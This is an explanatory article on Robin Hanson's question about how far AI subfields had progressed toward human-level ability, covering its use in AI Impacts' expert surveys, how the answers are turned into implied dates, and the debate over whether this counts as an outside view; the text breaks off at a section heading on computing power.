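# The 2016 AI researcher survey question on how far each subfield had come toward human-level ability

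## Robin Hanson's polling and the puzzle it raised

In the early 2010s, artificial intelligence researchers gave conflicting answers about the future of their field. When pollsters asked them what year machines would reach human-level ability, they typically named one three or four decades away. But when the economist Robin Hanson asked experienced researchers how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years, they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that rate, the rest would take centuries.

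Hanson's fractional progress question asks what share of the distance to human-level ability a research area has covered over a stated period. He began asking it informally in 2012. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts and several academic collaborators included a version in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a survey of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) credits the approach to Hanson and describes it as an approximation to an "outside view". In the survey's results, the very distant dates for human-level ability reappeared only among the few respondents with 20 or more years in their area.

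### Asking for a date

A direct forecast answers the question of when human-level AI will exist, or how likely it is by a given year. The main formal collection of such forecasts from the period is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for which the philosophers Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They thought phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" would tie the questionnaire to particular groups, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040 across all respondents, and 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI.

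The term has had a stricter meaning since 2016. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) use it only for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They note that earlier surveys set a lower bar and so should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. Definitions may therefore explain some of the gap between Hanson's answers and the direct forecasts, since a machine could do most jobs as well as a typical worker while several subfields of AI had not yet reached their own goals. But a looser definition seems unlikely to explain a gap of centuries.

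### The inside view and the outside view

Hanson's own explanation was that direct forecasts are too optimistic, which draws on a bias psychologists had described decades earlier. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel whose sales are being forecast. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how novels generally sell. People rely heavily on singular information, even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information.

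In planning, this neglect leads to what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their own deadlines. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people are bad at combining such chances intuitively. Kahneman and Tversky proposed looking up how long similar projects usually take instead of imagining the ways a plan could fail. Forecasting from the details of the case later became known as the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases as the outside view.

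In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attribute overly optimistic forecasts to an inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. Their example, reproduced in the post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, is a team that Kahneman assembled in the 1970s to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, each member wrote down how many more months a complete draft would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. Kahneman's team finished about eight years later.

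The expert's written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the expert had not connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one until someone asked. Hanson suspected that AI researchers might similarly hold a sober view of their field's record and a hopeful view of its future without ever comparing the two.

### Hanson's poll

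Hanson had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In August 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference for researchers who apply probability to AI, and compared the field with the one he remembered. In his blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the probability-related areas he knew best had come 5 to 10 percent of the way from their position 20 years earlier to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. He asked a few other attendees who had been in the field for 20 years the same questions, and they roughly agreed.

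For the next five years, Hanson kept asking people he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and added their answers to the post. In 2013 he clarified that respondents should judge a field as people conceived it 20 years earlier. He wanted to keep them from defining the field in hindsight around whatever had gone well.

| Added | Respondent | Where Hanson asked | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
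|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2012 | A few attendees | UAI | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticed |
| Oct 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Singularity Summit | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| Dec 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Artificial General Intelligence conference | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| Oct 2013 | Wendy Hall | Workshop on social computing | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
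| Oct 2013 | Claire Cardie | Same workshop | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given |
| Oct 2013 | Boi Faltings | Same workshop | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the period began | Not given |
| May 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Private event | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Sep 2014 | Timothy Meese | Closed workshop | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| Jan 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Closed meeting | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
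| Jan 2015 | Margaret Boden | Closed meeting | None in particular | 5% | Not given |
| Jul 2015 | David Kelley | Not given | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years |
| Apr 2016 | Henry Kautz | Not given | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years ago, now beyond it | Not given |
| Apr 2016 | Henry Kautz | Not given | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years |
| Jul 2016 | Jeff Legault | Not given | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years |
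| Sep 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Not given | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Peter Norvig spoke to Hanson after one of his talks in August 2014 but gave no percentage. He thought speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, and that search engines had far surpassed people at recalling relevant pages. He thought deeper question answering still had a long way to go.

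Nine of the 13 numerical answers fall between 5 and 10 percent, a surprisingly tight cluster for such a vague quantity. But respondents disagreed about constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values for many variables that jointly obey a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings and Kautz both considered it solved to a human standard long ago, while Rossi, an expert in the closely related area of constraint reasoning, put it at 10 percent, with progress slowing. Presumably they had different tasks in mind, or different ideas of how well humans do them, and Hanson's question specified neither.

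The respondents also disagreed about whether progress was accelerating, which matters for any extrapolation. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one respondent who saw acceleration, but the table below it marks four. Three of those four answers came between July 2015 and July 2016, and all three placed the acceleration within the previous five years. If the poll had stopped in early 2015, its results would have looked considerably more uniform.

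From the first answers, Hanson made an outside view calculation that human-level AI was "at least a century" away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries. He later used the estimate to support the premise of his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation, a human brain scanned in enough detail to run as software, and the book describes an economy of such minds, assuming that they arrive before anyone builds human-level AI by ordinary programming and statistics. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson defended that premise by estimating that the typical subfield would take two to four centuries to reach human-level ability at past rates of progress, while ems would take roughly one century. His view did not change much later, and he still gave 2150 as his median date in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator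 DALL-E were the current demonstrations.

Hanson's calculation may not count as an "outside view." Kahneman's expert could consult a set of other teams that had finished or quit, but there are no completed attempts at human-level AI to consult. Kahneman and Tversky themselves gave the date of a cure for leukemia as an example of a forecast for which little distributional information exists. Hanson instead used the earlier part of the same project. The curriculum team had that information too, since its members knew how long their first two chapters had taken, and Kahneman counts their reliance on it as part of the inside view. Hanson's method does resemble the original advice in rewording the question. Kahneman and Tversky observed that experts are more likely to think of past overruns when asked by what percentage costs will exceed a budget than when asked to name the cost.

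Hanson gave a somewhat different defense in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He accepted that most researchers say 40 or 50 years when asked for a date, but argued that one should not believe them because their answers are inconsistent when the question changes form. He said that people thinking about something abstract and distant trust simple theories and overlook messy details, whereas a researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for 20 years is aware of every remaining obstacle. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky warned that knowing a case in detail can make people optimistic by hiding the record of similar cases, while Hanson expected such knowledge to correct optimism. Hanson also granted that past experience would no longer be relevant if the "regime" changed, meaning the kinds of problems,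 tools, people and incentives in the field.

### The dispute over method

*The Age of Em* brought the poll a wider audience and a sharp critic. Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers in favor of experts he had met informally. Alexander also saw a double standard. Hanson demanded better evidence than a survey before he would believe that AI was near, yet for the date of brain emulation he relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked a single neuroscientist. Alexander called this an extreme case of "isolated demands for rigor". (A second complaint, that progress should speed up as money and technology improve, concerns the extrapolation and not the poll.)

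Luke Muehlhauser also worried about sampling. In his 2016 review of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, he listed "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" among the groups that nobody had selected by an objective criterion. He preferred Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group, the only sample he knew that avoided the usual faults. That ranking is fair, but it supports Alexander's case less than it might seem to, because only 29 people in that group replied. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 115 came from conferences that one or both of them organized, and 72 of those had attended meetings on artificial general intelligence, where people tend to be committed to achieving it. The formal surveys documented their selection of respondents far better than Hanson did, but they still had selection effects.

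Eleven days after the review appeared, the blogger Peter McCluskey took up Alexander's complaint in *AGI Timelines* (2016). He considered careful sampling one of the main things that distinguish science from wishful thinking, but he also noted that forecasters who ignore the outside view make large, well-documented errors. He went back to the forecasting writers Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver to see which mattered more, and decided that he had asked the wrong question. Neither writer suggests that better sampling, or a dogmatic preference for the outside view, wins forecasting contests. Tetlock advises balancing the inside and outside views, so McCluskey thought it better to have both approaches than to choose one.

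McCluskey also thought Hanson played down his experts' disagreement about whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down. He argued that the usefulness of the median subfield depends on what "subfield" means. If a subfield is a set of tasks that AI must master, such as vision or language, the median is a reasonable guide, though the slow subfields may matter even more. If it is a strategy for building intelligence, a few good strategies can make the rest obsolete, as neural networks seemed to be doing to genetic algorithms, and the median then mostly describes dead ends. Hanson's list contains both kinds. McCluskey gave about a 15 percent chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing, granting Hanson's assumptions about ems.

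### Grace's list of explanations

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who later led the 2016 survey, had described the conflict as a puzzle in January 2015, more than a year before this exchange. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015), she offered nine possible explanations and did not choose among them.

Two possible explanations concern the sample. Hanson had asked so few people that he might have happened to choose slow-moving subfields or researchers who are hard to impress, and the people willing to answer one question might differ from those willing to answer the other. A third is that Hanson's conversational manner might inspire modesty or agreement. He had published his own figure of 5 to 10 percent before most of the others answered, and most of their answers were in or near that range. The fourth is the bias Hanson had in mind, that asking for a date invites the inside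 view while asking about past progress invites the outside view.

Grace also acknowledged that one of the two questions might be so difficult that its answers are meaningless. Some evidence supports this for both questions. Experts in neighboring areas gave Hanson very different estimates, and the dates that Müller and Bostrom collected for a 50% chance of HLMI had a standard deviation of 153 years.

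Another of her explanations is that the two kinds of answer use mismatched scales. Researchers might expect the fraction covered to grow exponentially and yet not think of steady exponential growth as "acceleration". Someone who puts a field at 5 percent and expects that share to double every ten years could sincerely report no acceleration and still expect human-level ability in a little over four decades. If so, the two kinds of answer would be consistent, and the error would be in extrapolating linearly from the first.

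The researchers' views would also be consistent under the last two explanations. They might expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills, in which case the slow ones hardly matter. Or they might know something that past progress does not reflect and that gives them good reason to expect it to speed up.

Grace wanted a larger survey like Hanson's, to find out whether the gap came from the type of question or from his small, casual poll. She also suggested testing both types of question on similar predictions whose outcomes would be known sooner. This second proposal matters because a larger, written survey could remove doubts about Hanson's choice of people and his influence on them, but could not distinguish biased researchers from well-informed ones. Both would give early dates and report slow progress so far.

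## How the 2016 question worked and how answers become dates

For her larger survey in 2016, Grace and her collaborators emailed 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and offered to pay them for about 12 minutes of their time. Of these, 352 (21 percent) responded between May 3 and June 28. The invitation left out the topic to avoid mainly attracting people with strong opinions about it. Respondents were broadly similar to a random sample of those who had not replied, but had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years compared with 11.1. That difference may matter more for the fractional progress question than for most others, because the calculation uses the time each person has spent in their area.

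AI Impacts planned three routes to a date for human-level AI, in case the phrasing of any one of them skewed the answers. Respondents first got either the direct question about HLMI or a series of questions about occupations. The series ended with the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The third route, the fractional progress question, came later. The survey software gave each person a random selection of questions, so only some respondents saw this one, and 111 answered it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods notes that random selection makes a smaller group like this an unbiased sample of the larger one.

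The question order may have biased the fractional progress answers, because respondents had made a forecast about HLMI or full automation a few minutes earlier and might have wanted the two answers to agree. The effect is probably small, since few people would work out in their heads what date a percentage implies.

### The wording

Respondents first typed in the AI research area they had worked in for the longest time and the number of years they had spent in it. They then considered three levels of progress, which AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives as follows:

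- A: the state of the area when the respondent joined it
- B: its state at the time of the survey
- C: the state at which AI software would have "roughly human level abilities" at the area's tasks

The main question was what percentage of the distance from A to C the area had covered so far. Zero means the state of the area when the respondent entered it, not a complete lack of ability. An area already close to human level at that point could still be rated 5 percent if it had since closed only a twentieth of the remaining gap.

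Level C is also a lower bar than HLMI, since software only has to be roughly as good as people at one area's tasks. For some areas, it is hard to say what C would mean. Respondents named 42 areas, including speech recognition and robotics, where human performance is an obvious standard. But they also named optimization and Bayesian learning, which are mathematical methods that people hardly use without a computer. These are closer to what McCluskey's *AGI Timelines* calls strategies than to tasks that AI must master. Other respondents gave their area as "machine learning".

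Finally, respondents divided their time in the area into two halves and said whether progress had been faster in the first half, faster in the second, or about the same in both. Respondents would choose the second half whether progress had sped up slightly or tenfold, so the answers can suggest which way an extrapolation might be wrong, but not by how much. The halves were also short for many people, since the median career among the survey's respondents was six years.

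### What changed from Hanson's version

The 2016 survey asked respondents about the time they had worked in their area, however long that was. Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years' experience, and only about the past 20 years. For someone with six years' experience, the 2016 question covered 2010 to 2016, whereas Hanson's first respondents were looking back to 1992.

The 2016 sample was also narrower because it included only authors from machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020; "HLAI" means human-level AI), which calculates dates from both polls, notes that Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. Nobody in the 2016 sample named either area, and both might be necessary for human-level AI.

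A less obvious change is that the 2016 wording refers to the tasks "studied in this area" without saying when, whereas Hanson had specified the field as people saw it 20 years earlier. A respondent could therefore leave out goals that researchers had abandoned, which would make progress look faster, or include harder goals that researchers had since taken up, which would make progress look slower.

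### From a fraction to a date

Suppose that a respondent has spent *t* years in an area, and that the area has covered a fraction *f* of the distance from A to C in that time. Its average speed is *f*/*t* per year, and the distance still to cover is 1 − *f*. If the area keeps to that average speed, the implied time is the remaining distance divided by the speed:

implied time = (1 − *f*) ÷ (*f*/*t*) = *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*

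AI Impacts does the same calculation in two steps. It divides the years by the fraction to get the total time needed to reach human-level ability, then subtracts the years already elapsed. Because it counts from 2020, it also subtracts the years between the question and 2020, which is four for the 2016 survey.

If a researcher says a subfield covered 5 percent of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the whole distance would take 400 years at that rate, leaving 380. If the researcher gave that answer in 2012, 372 years were left in 2020, which is the median AI Impacts published for Hanson's poll. An answer of 10 percent in 20 years leaves 180 years. An answer of 20 percent in 10 years leaves 40, about as long as researchers typically say when pollsters ask them for a date.

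When *f* is small, a slight change in it greatly changes the implied time. The table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point change for someone with 20 years in an area.

| Fraction covered in 20 years | Implied time | Implied time if the answer were one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 years | 980 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 313 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 162 years |
| 20% | 80 years | 75 years |
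| 50% | 20 years | 19 years |

Respondents probably cannot tell 1 percent of the way to human level from 2 percent, but the choice between them changes the implied time by a thousand years. People also tend to answer in round numbers, and a respondent who hesitates between 5 and 10 percent is choosing between implied times of 380 and 180 years. Answers with small fractions would dominate a mean of the implied times, and four of the 2016 answers imply more than 1,000 years. AI Impacts reports medians, which extreme answers affect much less.

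If an area progresses at a constant rate, the date the formula gives does not depend on when the respondent joined, which matters for comparing the two polls. For example, suppose an area starts from nothing in 1996 and moves steadily toward human level in 2036. By 2016, someone who joined at the start has seen it cover half the distance in 20 years, so 20 years remain. Someone who joined in 2006, when a quarter of the distance was already covered, has seen it cover a third of the rest in 10 years, so 20 years remain by that estimate too. AI Impacts could therefore drop Hanson's fixed period without shifting the dates, provided that the rate was constant and that newcomers and veterans judged distances alike. If the two groups' answers give very different dates, at least one of those conditions does not hold.

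### Which subfields have to finish

AI Impacts states two assumptions behind its dates. The first is that AI will keep progressing at the average rate people have observed so far. It acknowledges that some respondents had noticed a change of pace, and that if the change continues, their areas will reach human level earlier or later than the formula implies.

The second assumption is that human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level. This is a compromise between requiring every subfield and requiring only a few, and the choice among these affects the date at least as much as the answers do. If every subfield is required, the date depends on the slowest one. In Hanson's poll that was human-understandable explanation, where an answer of under 0.5 percent in 20 years implies a wait of at least 3,980 years. If only a few are required, the date depends on the fastest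 ones. Natural language processing, at 20 percent, would take 80 years, and two of Hanson's respondents thought constraint satisfaction had already reached human level.

Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* that human-level AI probably requires human-level ability in most subfields, and so would take even longer than the median subfield. AI Impacts mentions the opposite possibility, which Grace had raised in 2015, that a few fast subfields might be enough. It also notes that some necessary subfields may not exist yet, so there may be no one to ask about them.

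In the 2016 calculation, AI Impacts took the median across individual answers, not across subfields, so a subfield counts once for each respondent who named it and is left out if nobody did. The result therefore depends on where machine learning researchers were working in 2016 as well as how fast each subfield was moving.

AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers. It excluded the four that put an area at 100 percent or more because it was interested in how much progress remained in areas that had not yet reached human level. In the formula, 100 percent gives an implied time of zero, and anything higher gives a negative number, meaning the area had already passed human level.

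The median could have included these answers by ranking them as the earliest. They arguably belong there under the second assumption, since an area that has already reached human level counts toward the half that must reach it. Excluding them makes the median later, but only by two places in a ranking of 111. The effect is also tiny in Hanson's poll, where the median implied time is 372 years from 2020 with the two answers past human level and 374 years without them.

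### Whether this is an outside view

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats these questions word for word under the heading "HLMI Outside view". The label is defensible because respondents look back at a record and do not have to imagine how the future will unfold. But Kahneman and others count extrapolation from a project's own record as part of the inside view.

*Inside outside view*, a reference page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, uses almost the same calculation as an example of the inside view. Someone who gets 20 percent of a project done per day expects to finish in five days. The outside view is that this person finished all their previous projects just before the deadline, so they will probably finish this one then too.

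Hanson had come across a similar classification years before his poll. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Hanson (2005) quoted a review in which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers list "extrapolating trends" among the methods of inside forecasters. In the same message, he described the outside view as looking at how long similar innovations had taken in the past.

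Kahneman writes that extrapolation misled his curriculum team because the chapters they wrote first were easier than the later ones, their commitment was probably at its peak, and they could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that would delay them. AI researchers may face similar problems, with the added difficulty that nobody has seen level C, whereas the team knew how many chapters it planned to write. A respondent's percentage therefore combines a memory of past progress with a guess about how hard the unsolved problems will be. That guess depends on the details of the case, which an outside view is supposed to ignore.

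Part of the difficulty is that people use the term "outside view" loosely. According to LessWrong, one argument for replacing it with more precise words is that its meaning has expanded too much. "Trend extrapolation" would be a better name for what Hanson and AI Impacts did. It would also avoid a misleading link to the evidence for the outside view, which comes largely from forecasts based on completed cases.

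A stricter outside view would need a set of such cases, and it is unclear which to use. When Hanson argued that people should forecast technology from classes of similar past cases, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on a different class and nothing can settle the dispute. Yudkowsky added that the experiments supporting the outside view compared very similar events, such as one year's Christmas shopping and the next. Past inventions resemble one another much less.

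Four answers in the 2016 survey and two in Hanson's poll put an area at or beyond human level. Those areas are the closest these polls have to completed cases. Researchers could ask how long each area took to get there and how far along the people working in it thought they were at the halfway point. That would test whether experts can judge such fractions at all, but six answers are too few to support a forecast.

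## What the answers implied, compared with direct forecasts

For almost four years, the 2016 implied times appeared only as a graph on AI Impacts' results page. Grace and her collaborators left them out of their 2017 paper. Asya Bergal calculated the medians for AI Impacts in April 2020, using 107 of the 111 answers. The median for the whole sample was 36 years from 2020, or 40 years from 2016. Hanson's poll had given a figure about ten times as large.

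| Respondents | Answers | Median implied time from 2016 | From 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 40 years | 36 years | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 28 years | 24 years | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 90 years | 86 years | 2106 |
| 20 years or more (also in the row above) | 8 | 146 years | 142 years | 2162 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 (as published) | 36 years | 32 years | 2052 |
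| Narrow areas | 70 (as published) | 48 years | 44 years | 2064 |
| Hanson's poll | About 15 | 376 years | 372 years | 2392 |

Hanson suggested the split by experience in a February 2020 email, proposing to limit the 2016 sample to people with at least 20 years in their field, as in his own poll. He had used the 20-year rule since 2012, so he did not choose it to fit these data. This matters because picking a subgroup after seeing the overall result is often a way to get the answer one wants.

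The split by breadth is less reliable. The published groups of 69 and 70 add up to 139, but only 107 answers were used. The groups do not seem to overlap, because three of the four answers above 1,000 years are in the broad group and one is in the narrow group, so one of the counts is probably wrong. It may be a copying error, since 69 is also the number of people with under ten years' experience.

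Bergal guessed that progress in machine learning as a whole might be a better guide to human-level AI than progress in one part of it. But if the medians are right, the answers put human-level machine learning 12 years before human-level ability in a typical narrow area. This is odd, because human-level machine learning would presumably include human-level vision, language and so on, and so should arrive later. Perhaps people who named the whole field were thinking of its most successful parts, or perhaps "the tasks studied in this area" meant little to them when the area was all of machine learning.

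### The match with direct forecasts

To forecast HLMI directly, some respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it, and others gave the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The questions about full automation of labor came in the same two versions. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues combined answers to the two versions by fitting a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves.

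| 2016 question | Result |
|---|---|
| Fractional progress, extrapolated at a constant rate | Median of 40 years |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Median of 40 years |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | Median of 30% |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 50% chance in 45 years |
| Years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor | Median of 90 years |
| Full automation of labor, both versions combined | 50% chance in 122 years |

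Extrapolation gave far longer times than direct forecasts in Hanson's poll and among the eight veterans in the 2016 survey. But in the survey's full sample, the median extrapolated time was the same as the median direct forecast for HLMI, and less than half the forecast for full automation.

The exact match at 40 years is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on using one version of the HLMI question. Respondents who got the other version typically gave only a 30 percent chance by that time, so they would have reached an even chance later. Some medians are also likely to match by chance when there are this many to compare. For example, the implied time for people with ten or more years' experience was 90 years, the same as the median for full automation, but that match means little.

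The direct forecasts also differ from each other by more than the two methods do. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job, so HLMI should not come before full automation, but respondents put HLMI 50 years earlier. AI Impacts notes that they even put HLMI before the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, for which the median forecast was 50 years. As with machine learning and its narrow areas, respondents gave an earlier date for the whole than for some of its parts.

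Finally, the two medians describe different events, and human-level ability in one area is easier to reach than HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say it would still be surprising if most people saw their own field on course to reach human level much earlier or much later than HLMI. The match between the medians is best read as passing this rough consistency check.

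### Why experienced researchers' answers imply longer times

In 2016, newcomers' and veterans' answers implied dates for human-level ability more than a century apart, so either progress had not been steady or the two groups judged the same distance differently.

The survey has some evidence against a constant rate of progress. In the 2017 paper, 67 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 10 percent said it had been faster in the first. (A table in the paper's supplement has 65 and 11 percent.) A majority of every subgroup Bergal looked at, including the veterans, reported acceleration. In Hanson's poll, only four of the nine people who answered (44 percent) did, but one different answer would have moved that share by 11 points.

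If progress accelerates, two people's answers can imply different times for reaching human level even when they agree about everything that happened. Suppose a field needs 100 units of progress to reach human level and advances 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive five-year periods, leaving 85. Four researchers, who each joined at the start of a different period, are then asked how far the field has come since they joined.

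| Years in the field | Progress seen | Distance left on joining | Correct answer | Implied time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 units | 100 units | 15% | 113 years |
| 15 | 14 units | 99 units | 14% | 91 years |
| 10 | 12 units | 97 units | 12% | 71 years |
| 5 | 8 units | 93 units | 9% | 53 years |

All four answers are accurate. The veteran's implied time is twice the newcomer's because the veteran's average includes the slow early years. If progress keeps doubling, the field will advance 16 units in the next five years, 32 in the five after that, and the last 37 in about three more, reaching human level in about 13 years. In that case both extrapolations are much too long, and the veteran's is further off. If progress instead falls back to its 20-year average, the veteran's figure is right and the newcomer's is too short.

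The gap in the survey was larger than in this example. The veterans' median of 146 years is about five times the median for people with under ten years' experience. Acceleration can produce a gap this large only if it is extreme. Suppose a field made no progress until the newcomer arrived. The newcomer and the veteran have then seen the same progress and give the same percentage, so the implied time for a veteran with 20 years' experience is four times that for a newcomer with five. Acceleration can't produce a larger gap between those two people. Some veterans had presumably worked in their field for more than 20 years and many newcomers for less than five, so a factor of five is possible, but only if nearly all the progress was very recent.

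Other explanations probably account for some of it. Bergal suggests that less experienced researchers overestimate how significant progress is. They may mistake one run of good results for a large part of the progress needed to reach human-level ability because they haven't seen earlier runs stall. Newcomers may also have gone into areas that were moving quickly, in which case newcomers and veterans were describing different areas and could both be right.

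People may give roughly the same percentage however long they have worked in an area, in which case the implied time would mostly reflect the length of their experience. Someone with 20 years' experience and an implied time of 146 years must have answered 12 percent, while someone with five years' experience and an implied time of 28 years must have answered 15 percent. Medians do not convert exactly into typical answers, but these percentages are close for periods that differ by a factor of four. A respondent who always answers 15 percent would have an implied time of 28 years after five years in an area and 113 years after 20, with no change in their view of the field.

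The 12 percent figure is also not far above the 5 to 10 percent that Hanson usually heard. The formula turns small differences between low percentages into large differences in years, so his poll and the 2016 veterans look far apart when their answers are converted to 376 and 146 years.

Veterans' direct forecasts do not suggest that they are simply more pessimistic about AI. In a regression in the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues found no clear relationship between seniority and the expected date of HLMI. Researchers who were one standard deviation more senior gave times about 10 percent longer, which could easily be chance. Grace and colleagues measured seniority as years since starting a PhD, which is not quite the same as years in an area, but a tendency strong enough to multiply implied times by five should still have shown up. So Hanson's puzzle may remain for experienced researchers,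 who report slow progress but do not give noticeably later dates. A better test would compare the eight veterans' own answers to both kinds of question, which Bergal's analysis does not do.

With only eight answers, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so a couple of different respondents could have moved it by decades. Even if the eight were a random sample of all such veterans, a roughly 93 percent confidence interval for the median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. One of the eight answers implied more than 1,000 years. The general pattern is better supported than the figure of 146, because the answers of the 38 people with ten or more years' experience also implied much longer times than those of the 69 with less.

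### Which of Grace's explanations survive

Of the explanations Grace listed in 2015, the 2016 results most clearly support the one that Hanson's choice of people mattered. Limiting the 2016 sample to people as experienced as his moves the median most of the way from 40 years to about 150. The subfields may matter too, because the median still falls short of 376 years and several of Hanson's respondents worked outside machine learning.

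The results weaken two other explanations based on how Hanson ran his poll. The eight veterans answered a written questionnaire without him, so his conversational manner cannot be necessary for long implied times. The cause also cannot be that different people are willing to answer each kind of question, because the 2016 survey drew both sets of answers from one pool of respondents, who agreed to take part before they knew which questions they would get.

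Hanson's explanation is that people are optimistic when asked for a date, and that asking about past progress corrects this. The results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because the full sample's answers did not imply long times. The question might still correct optimism, but only for people with a long record to look back on. This is close to what Hanson said in 2019 about researchers who have worked on the same problems for 20 years.

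Grace had also wondered whether people might expect exponential growth without calling it "acceleration". The 2016 question did not use that word, and two-thirds of respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their time in the field. This fits her suggestion, but the share could also be higher than in Hanson's poll because the survey came later, since most reports of acceleration in his poll came from 2015 and 2016.

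Her suspicion that the answers might be meaningless is still a serious concern. The agreement between the overall medians is slight evidence against it. The similar percentages from people with very different lengths of experience support it, as does the 50-year gap between HLMI and full automation.

### The question in later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 but did not report the answers on its results page. Grace and colleagues later published only the answers about pace. In their paper, 56 percent said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 18 percent said the first half. The paper does not give the time to human-level ability implied by the 2022 answers, but AI Impacts released an anonymized dataset from which others could presumably calculate it.

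The 2022 survey could also be used to test the explanations above. AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey and gave those who took part the same questions as before, so that it could compare their answers over time. Someone who answered 15 percent in 2016, after five years in an area, should answer about 33 percent in 2022, after 11 years, if the pace has held and their idea of how far away human level is has not changed. An answer above 33 percent would suggest that progress had sped up. Another answer of 15 percent would suggest that progress had stopped, that human level now looked further away, or that the first answer was never a meaningful estimate. The 2022 results page does not include this comparison.

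The 2023 survey repeated the question, and this time Grace and colleagues extrapolated from the answers. The median extrapolated estimate was 19 years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for full automation. As in 2016, most respondents (60 percent) said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17 percent said it had been faster in the first.

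The 19-year figure may not be quite comparable with the 40 years from 2016. The formula printed in the paper does not subtract the years respondents had already worked. If the calculation followed that formula, the median time remaining was nearer 14 years, since respondents had typically spent five years in their area. The 2023 analysis also kept answers of exactly 100 percent, which Bergal had excluded. Even so, the implied time had fallen by at least half in seven years. The paper does not break the figure down by experience, so it does not show whether the answers of more experienced researchers still imply much longer times.

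The 2024 survey, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, probably kept the question too, because Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the surveys have used almost entirely identical questions every year.

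## Whether progress at a constant rate was a sound assumption

The times implied by these polls range from 19 years to nearly four centuries, and all assume that a field will keep progressing at its past average rate. Mark Xu argued against that assumption in an essay based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. Xu pointed out that AI's past progress took place while computing power grew enormously. If the same growth continued for centuries, it would supply far more computing power than human-level AI could plausibly need.

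### The computing power behind past progress

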